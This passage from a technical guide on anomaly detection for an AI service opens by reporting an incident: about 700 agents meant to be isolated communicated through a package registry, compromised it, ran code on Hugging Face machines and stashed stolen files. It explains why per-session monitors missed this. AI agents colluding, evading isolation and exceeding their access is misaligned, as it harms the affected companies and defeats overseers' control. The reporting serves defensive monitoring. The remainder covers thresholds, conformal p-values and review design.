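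The earliest were in an internal package registry, a server from which the agents could install software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, in May agents were already using the registry to communicate, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, writes that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity six days later, on 19 July.

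SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes another trace, the histories of two public Hugging Face repositories that the attack used to store tools and stolen files. The histories listed 544 objects. Hugging Face's security team also detected the intrusion, and reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its own logs and from agent logs recovered from an outside machine. The company says in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) that it used GLM 5.2, an open-source model, in the investigation.

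Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack, shows activity spiking on the third of five days. A usage baseline might have flagged the spike, but the replay is a reconstruction, and the spike is not evidence that a volume alert revealed the attack.

InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. The inquiry found that roughly 700 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, communicated and pursued goals that none could have achieved alone. Such coordination is a collective anomaly across sessions. Every detector in this section scores one session at a time, so none has a feature for contact between agents.

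An operator could add a feature to the detector by combining the agents' traces with the logs of the systems they share. According to SC Media, the test environment allowed network access only for installing packages through the registry. In a setup like that, a useful feature is the number of other sessions that read something a given session wrote. This number should normally be zero.

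## Thresholds, false alarms and upkeep

All the detectors in the earlier sections produce scores, and the operator has to decide which scores warrant review. That decision depends heavily on how rare harmful records are.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose that 20 of the example service's 200,000 daily requests are harmful, and that a detector has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It flags 18 of the 20 harmful requests, along with 1 per cent of the other 199,980, or about 2,000. Its precision is 18 ÷ 2,018, or 0.9 per cent, so a reviewer would read about 110 harmless requests for each harmful one. In general,

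precision = π × r ÷ (π × r + (1 − π) × f)

where π is the share of harmful records (the base rate), r is the recall and f is the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 18 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 2 | 90% |

Better recall hardly improves precision. A detector that caught all 20 harmful requests at a false positive rate of 1 per cent would still have a precision of 1 per cent.

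*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates the share of alarms that would be genuine on a small computer network that each day has a million log records and two intrusions affecting ten records each. Even with perfect recall, only 66 per cent of alarms are genuine at a false positive rate of 0.001 per cent, and about 2 per cent are genuine at a rate of 0.1 per cent. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

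Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) gives further reasons why anomaly detection had rarely worked in real networks. Errors have serious consequences, normal traffic varies enormously, and good test data is scarce. An alert shows only that something is unusual, so somebody still has to work out what it means for the business. Sommer and Paxson recommend giving each detector a narrow task. At the example service, a detector for the refund agent is much more likely to work than one for "strange requests" from all 2,000 customers.

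### PyOD's contamination setting

PyOD sets its threshold with a number called contamination, which stands for the share of anomalies in the training data. According to PyOD's *API CheatSheet*, the default is 0.1, as in `EmbeddingOD`, so PyOD flags the most abnormal tenth of the training records. If the example service refits a detector every night on its table of 2,000 keys, PyOD labels 200 of them as outliers each night, whether 40 are fraudulent or none are.

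The operator rarely knows the true share of anomalies, and even if they did, the strangest records might not be the harmful ones. The setting is more useful as a choice of alert rate. A value of 0.025, for example, flags 50 of the 2,000 keys. New records may exceed the threshold more often than that, because a detector can score them higher than equally normal records it trained on.

By default, PyOD's `predict_proba` function rescales scores linearly to run from 0 to 1, so its output isn't the probability that a record is harmful. If the training scores range from 0 to 50, a score of 45 becomes 0.9, but a single training record with a score of 500 would turn the same 45 into 0.09. PyThresh, a toolkit designed to work with PyOD, calculates a threshold from the scores, so the operator doesn't have to guess the contamination (the share of records that are anomalous). However, this threshold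 doesn't account for how many alerts reviewers have time to check.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal p-values let the operator choose a false positive rate directly. The operator sets aside *n* normal records that the detector hasn't trained on, called calibration records, and scores them. For a new record,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration records score at least as high as a new record, the new record's p-value is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.005. A normal record from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 0.5 per cent chance of being in the top five. Flagging every record with a p-value of 0.005 or less therefore gives a false positive rate of at most 0.5 per cent. This limit holds for any detector that scores all records by the same fixed rule, although a poor detector will find few anomalies.

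With n clean calibration records, the p-value cannot be lower than 1 ÷ (n + 1). To flag requests at a rate of 0.009 per cent, the operator needs n + 1 to be at least 1 ÷ 0.00009, which requires at least 11,111 records. With fewer, no request can raise an alert at that threshold, however unusual it is.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents `nonconform`, a package that adds these p-values to detectors from PyOD and scikit-learn. According to the paper, some PyOD detectors, including ECOD, are incompatible because their scores don't come from a fixed function after training. The isolation forest and LOF are compatible. For small datasets, the package can also divide the data into ten parts and score each part with a detector trained on the other nine, so every record is used for both training and calibration. This takes ten times as many training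 runs and weakens the guarantee.

### Unlucky and outdated calibration sets

The guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the distribution of the actual false positive rate for a single set. With 11,111 records and a target of 0.009 per cent, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the actual rate has about a 14 per cent chance of being more than twice the target. In that case, the example service would get over 36 false alerts a day instead of 18. Ten times as many calibration records would reduce the chance of exceeding twice the target to about 0.5 per cent.

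Bates and colleagues also offer corrections that raise the p-values so that the guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as at least 90 per cent. With one of these corrections, the smallest possible p-value is about 4.6 divided by the number of calibration records, so the example service would need about 51,000 records instead of 11,111.

The calibration records also have to resemble the new ones. A sample from one afternoon, or mostly from the five largest customers, won't represent a normal week. If only the mix of customers has changed, the operator can reweight the sample. Suppose marketing agencies sent 10 per cent of the calibration requests but now send 30 per cent of the traffic. Each agency request then gets a weight of 3, and every other request a weight of 0.78. Hennhöfer and colleagues caution that this works only if normal use within each group is unchanged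 and the sample covers every group. If the service had no hospital customers in August, reweighting August's requests can't show what is normal for a hospital.

### Controlling the share of false alerts

Capping the false positive rate limits how often normal records raise an alert. Reviewers may care more about the share of their alerts that are false, called the false discovery rate, which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls.

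Suppose the example service scores its 2,000 keys each night and wants at most 20 per cent of its alerts to be false on average. It calculates each key's p-value from 19,999 normal key-days and ranks the keys from lowest p-value to highest. Each key's limit is its rank ÷ 2,000 × 0.2.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.00015 | 0.0002 | Yes |
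| 3 | 0.00035 | 0.0003 | No |
| 4 | 0.00040 | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.00090 | 0.0005 | No |

If the fourth key is the last one within its limit, the procedure flags the first four, including the third. Among 2,000 normal keys, about 0.8 would have a p-value of 0.0004 or less by chance, and 0.8 is 20 per cent of the four flagged.

All the p-values depend on the same calibration set, so if its scores happen to be low, every key looks more anomalous than it should. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this dependence the main challenge in applying multiple-testing procedures to conformal p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate despite this dependence.

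A small calibration set can prevent the procedure from detecting isolated events. With 999 normal key-days, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, which is above the limit for the first nine ranks. A single stolen key would raise an alert only if at least nine other keys also looked unusual that night.

The 20 per cent is also only an average. On a night with no real anomalies, every alert is false, and the procedure allows for alerts on up to one such night in five. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) provides bounds on the actual share of false alerts, which matters more to a reviewer with a fixed number of hours. "False" here means only that the record came from the normal distribution. A harmless event such as a shop's sale can count as a true discovery, so the share of alerts that reveal harm may be far below 80 per cent.

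### A fixed daily review budget

Many teams can skip the statistics and choose the number of cases to review based on the time they have. If one reviewer spends ten minutes on each case, 50 cases fill a working day, so the operator sends the 50 highest-scoring cases for review each day. The order of the alerts is then crucial, because a random 50 of the 2,018 alerts in the first example would contain a harmful request only about every other day.

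A fixed budget of 50 cases a day wastes reviewers' time on quiet days and is too small during an attack. The operator can set a minimum score, below which cases need no review, and add a second alarm for days when the 51st case also scores unusually high. Someone must then be available to review extra cases at short notice.

Related alerts should form one case, or the 40 fraudulent accounts could take 40 of the 50 places. Reserving places for each kind of detector, for example 30 for accounts, 10 for agent sessions and 10 for changes in the models, keeps one noisy detector from filling the list. However, this split can leave out the 31st account even when it is more suspicious than the tenth agent session.

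### Combining scores across requests, sessions and accounts

Reviewing accounts instead of requests can raise the base rate. If the 20 harmful requests come from two keys, 0.1 per cent of keys are harmful, compared with 0.01 per cent of requests. With the same recall and false positive rate as before, the operator gets about 20 false alerts a day instead of 2,000, and precision rises from 0.9 to 8 per cent.

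The operator needs to combine many request scores into one account score. An average can hide 20 harmful requests among the online shop's 2,400. Using the highest score causes more false alarms for busy customers. If 0.1 per cent of normal requests score above a given level, a key with ten requests in a day has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding that level at least once, and the shop has a 91 per cent chance.

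Fisher's method combines p-values by calculating −2 × Σ ln p. Ten requests with a p-value of 0.1 each are individually unremarkable, but their combined p-value is about 0.0008 if they are independent. Conformal p-values from one calibration set are not independent, and Bates and colleagues show that this can cause too many false alarms. With three times as many tests as calibration records, an intended false alarm rate of 5 per cent becomes 20.5 per cent. Requests from one customer also tend to resemble one another, which makes the problem worse.

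Treating the combined number as a new score is safer. The operator calculates it for many normal key-days, preferably from customers with similar traffic, and compares each new key-day's score with theirs. The same works for agent sessions if the operator compares the highest step score with those of normal sessions of about the same length. Calibrating on key-days leaves far fewer records, because a month has 6 million requests but only 60,000 key-days, many of them from the same customers.

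PyOD's `MultiModalOD` class combines different kinds of evidence about the same record. It puts the scores from, say, a text detector and a usage detector on the same scale and takes the average, maximum or median. If one kind of data is missing, it fills in a score of 0, the training average. Suppose an alert requires an average of 2.1 and a customer has opted out of text logging. The usage score alone must then reach 4.2, so the service monitors that customer less strictly than others. PyOD recommends custom thresholds in such cases, which here means calibrating separately for customers without text.

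Combining evidence over time means waiting before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when few users are attackers, while ignoring the signals makes the system useless, and proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. The example service could wait for a second signal before suspending an account for odd prompts, but it should immediately stop an agent that is about to e-mail a customer list.

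### Retraining after drift

Normal activity changes when customers join or leave, the operator replaces a model, or people find new uses for the service. An old baseline then produces more and more false alerts.

The easiest remedy is to keep the detector and replace only the calibration scores. If a new model writes longer answers for everyone, most scores may rise by a similar amount, and new calibration scores will rise with them. `nonconform` can recalibrate a detector that the operator has already fitted. The service receives 11,111 requests in about 80 minutes, but the sample should cover at least a week so that it includes nights and weekends. If the change affects some customers much more than others, the detector may rank them in the wrong order. Recalibration can't correct that, so the operator has to refit the detector.

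A monthly schedule is simple but may be too slow after a major update. `nonconform` can also run a sequential betting test, like those described earlier for model outputs, on the stream of p-values. An alarm shows that the stream no longer matches the calibration set, but the cause could be a new product or a new group of fraudsters. Someone should look at the records before the operator refits the detector, or it may learn to treat the fraud as normal.

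A refitted detector can also be worse than the old one, so the operator can run both for two weeks and compare their alerts before switching. During that time, the reviewers have to divide their 50 cases between the two detectors' alerts.

### Harmful records in the baseline

If the fraudsters were already active in September, they sent about 1.8 per cent of the requests that month. A random calibration set of 11,111 requests would contain about 200 of theirs. Even if all 200 scored higher than every normal request, a typical new payment reminder from the group would have a p-value of about 100 ÷ 11,112, or 0.9 per cent. That is a hundred times the threshold of 0.009 per cent, so the reminder would raise no alert.

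Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) measured this effect and compared several remedies in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*. In one set of image experiments, 5 per cent of the calibration records were outliers and the target false positive rate was 1 per cent.

| Treatment of the calibration set | False positive rate | Outliers detected, relative to no treatment |
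|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Remove the top 5% without checking | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| Check the top 50 and remove the outliers | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Remove every outlier (rarely possible) | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| Use only 50 random records, checked by hand | 0% | 0 |

Removing the highest scores without checking them detects the most outliers, but it also removes normal records and raises the false positive rate to more than three times the intended level. Using the 50 random records detects no outliers because the lowest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 per cent. Checking the 50 highest scores takes the reviewer about one day and gives nearly the same result as a perfectly clean set.

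At the example service, 50 checks would leave about 150 of the fraudsters' 200 requests in place. But once the reviewer recognises a few of the fraudsters' requests, the operator can remove everything from the same accounts and check the next 50. The results also depend on harmful records usually scoring higher than normal ones. Bashari and colleagues warn that if harmful records score lower, contamination can raise the false positive rate instead of lowering it.

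### Feedback from reviewers

Reviewers' verdicts can reduce repeated false alerts and provide labelled examples for a classifier. However, reviewers see only what the detectors flag, so a classifier trained on their verdicts may find only the kinds of cases the detectors already flag.

The usual remedy is to add randomly chosen cases, but they give little information about rare harm. If reviewers check 300 random requests in a month and find nothing harmful, the true share could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 2,000 requests a day. Reviewers' time is usually better spent on cases just below the threshold, which show whether it is too high.

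Exceptions for harmless activity need limits. Suppose the accounting firm explains that 400 requests on a Sunday night were a planned batch job. If the operator turns off night alerts for that key, a thief can use it at night without triggering them. A narrower exception could cover only the last Sunday of each month, up to 500 requests, and expire after three months. This takes more work to maintain, and the firm will occasionally trigger an alert by running the job a week late.

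Reviewers can also disagree or become careless after weeks of false alerts. Giving two people the same 5 cases a day reveals disagreements and uses a tenth of the budget. The operator can slip a few staged cases into the list to see whether reviewers still recognise them.

### Redaction and retention limits

Redaction protects customers but can remove evidence that a detector needs. If it replaces every card number in the log with "[card]", nobody can see that a refund went to a different card from the one used for the order.

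The operator can still make this comparison by storing a hash of each card number, as gateways do with API keys. The hash should be computed with a secret key, and the operator should protect that key, because anyone who gets it can try every possible card or order number until one produces the stored hash. Hashes also don't preserve similarity, so two spellings of the same address give unrelated hashes.

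To keep enough history for a baseline, the operator can delete the text after seven days and store hourly totals for longer. A year of totals for 2,000 keys is only about 17.5 million rows. The operator can also store calibration scores without the underlying records, but refitting the detector requires those records. Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so an operator who changes the embedding model after deleting the text has to run both models side by side until the new one has enough history.

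Saved detectors can also contain customer data. A nearest-neighbour detector, for example, stores its training records, so deleting a customer's log rows doesn't remove that customer from the detector. Refitting at least once per retention period solves this, but the operator then loses the fixed older baseline that would expose slow changes. Keeping only totals for that baseline is a reasonable compromise.

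### People who adapt to the detector

Machine faults usually recur in the same forms, but people who misuse a service may change their methods when the old ones stop working. If a detector updates its own baseline, they may also shift that baseline gradually until it treats misuse as normal.

The operator can avoid revealing exact thresholds and combine signals that are hard to change together, such as payment details, timing and content. Keeping thresholds secret also makes it harder for honest customers to understand or challenge a suspension. Delaying a suspension until the operator has traced all the linked accounts gives a group less information about how it was detected, but any harm continues in the meantime. The operator should also check older detectors occasionally for a fall in confirmed cases, which may mean that the misuse has stopped or that the detector now misses it.

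### Designing a local test

Operators can't tell from published results how a detector will perform on their own service, so they need to test it on their own logs. The example service could train on June and July, calibrate on August and test on September. It should also leave 400 of the 2,000 keys out of training and calibration, so that the September results show how the detector handles new customers as well as the familiar ones behind the other 1,600 keys. Splitting the log at random instead would inflate the results for both groups.

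Confirmed cases are usually too rare to test detectors on, so the operator adds staged events to September's data. Each event should be added in several sizes, because every detector can do well on an event that is easy to detect.

| Event | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | 20 extra requests a night | 100 | 400 |
| Linked accounts | 5 accounts | 20 | 40 |
| Damaged model copy | Loops in 0.3% of answers | 1% | 3% |
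| Hijacked agent | One altered argument | One added tool call | Two added tool calls |

The operator should add the staged events to the raw log at random times and under random keys, before the software calculates any totals or baselines. The events must otherwise look like real records. If staged requests lack a field that real ones have, the detector may simply find the missing field. It is best to stage agent attacks on a test copy of the agent, so that the tools' responses are genuine. The operator should keep some events hidden until all the settings are final.

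Accuracy is a poor measure when harmful requests are rare. If 20 of 200,000 requests are harmful, a detector that never raises an alert is 99.99 per cent accurate. *Next-Generation Cyberattack Detection with Large Language Models* (Chagna and Goldschmidt, 2026) reports that LogBERT was 79 per cent accurate on a test in which it found none of 2,000 attacks. This result calls for caution, because LogBERT found a third of the attacks when the test contained nothing else, and the share of attacks shouldn't normally affect how a detector scores each one. Even if the result is unreliable, a detector that labels nearly everything normal can still have high accuracy when attacks are rare.

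Two better measures are recall within the review budget and delay to detection. To measure recall, the operator counts how many staged events appear among the 50 cases that a reviewer would have seen each day. If 40 of 50 staged key thefts appear there, recall is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 67 to 89 per cent. The operator should compare this with the recall of a simple usage baseline under the same budget. Choosing 50 of the 2,000 keys at random each day would find 2.5 per cent of one-day thefts on average.

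Detection delay is the time between the first harmful request and a reviewer opening the case. If a theft starts at 2 a.m. on Sunday, the nightly table is ready at midnight and the reviewer arrives at 9 a.m. on Monday, the delay is 31 hours. An hourly alert that pages someone could reduce it to about one hour, but false alarms would also wake that person. Missed events should count as never detected, because an average over detected events alone would favour a detector that finds only the fastest and most obvious thefts.

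Staged events can't measure precision, because nobody knows how many unlabelled anomalies the September data contains. The operator can estimate precision by running the detector for two weeks without acting automatically on its alerts and having reviewers judge the top 50 cases each day. If the 700 cases are independent and 10 per cent are genuine, the estimate is accurate to within about two percentage points. Repeated alerts about the same few customers would widen that margin.
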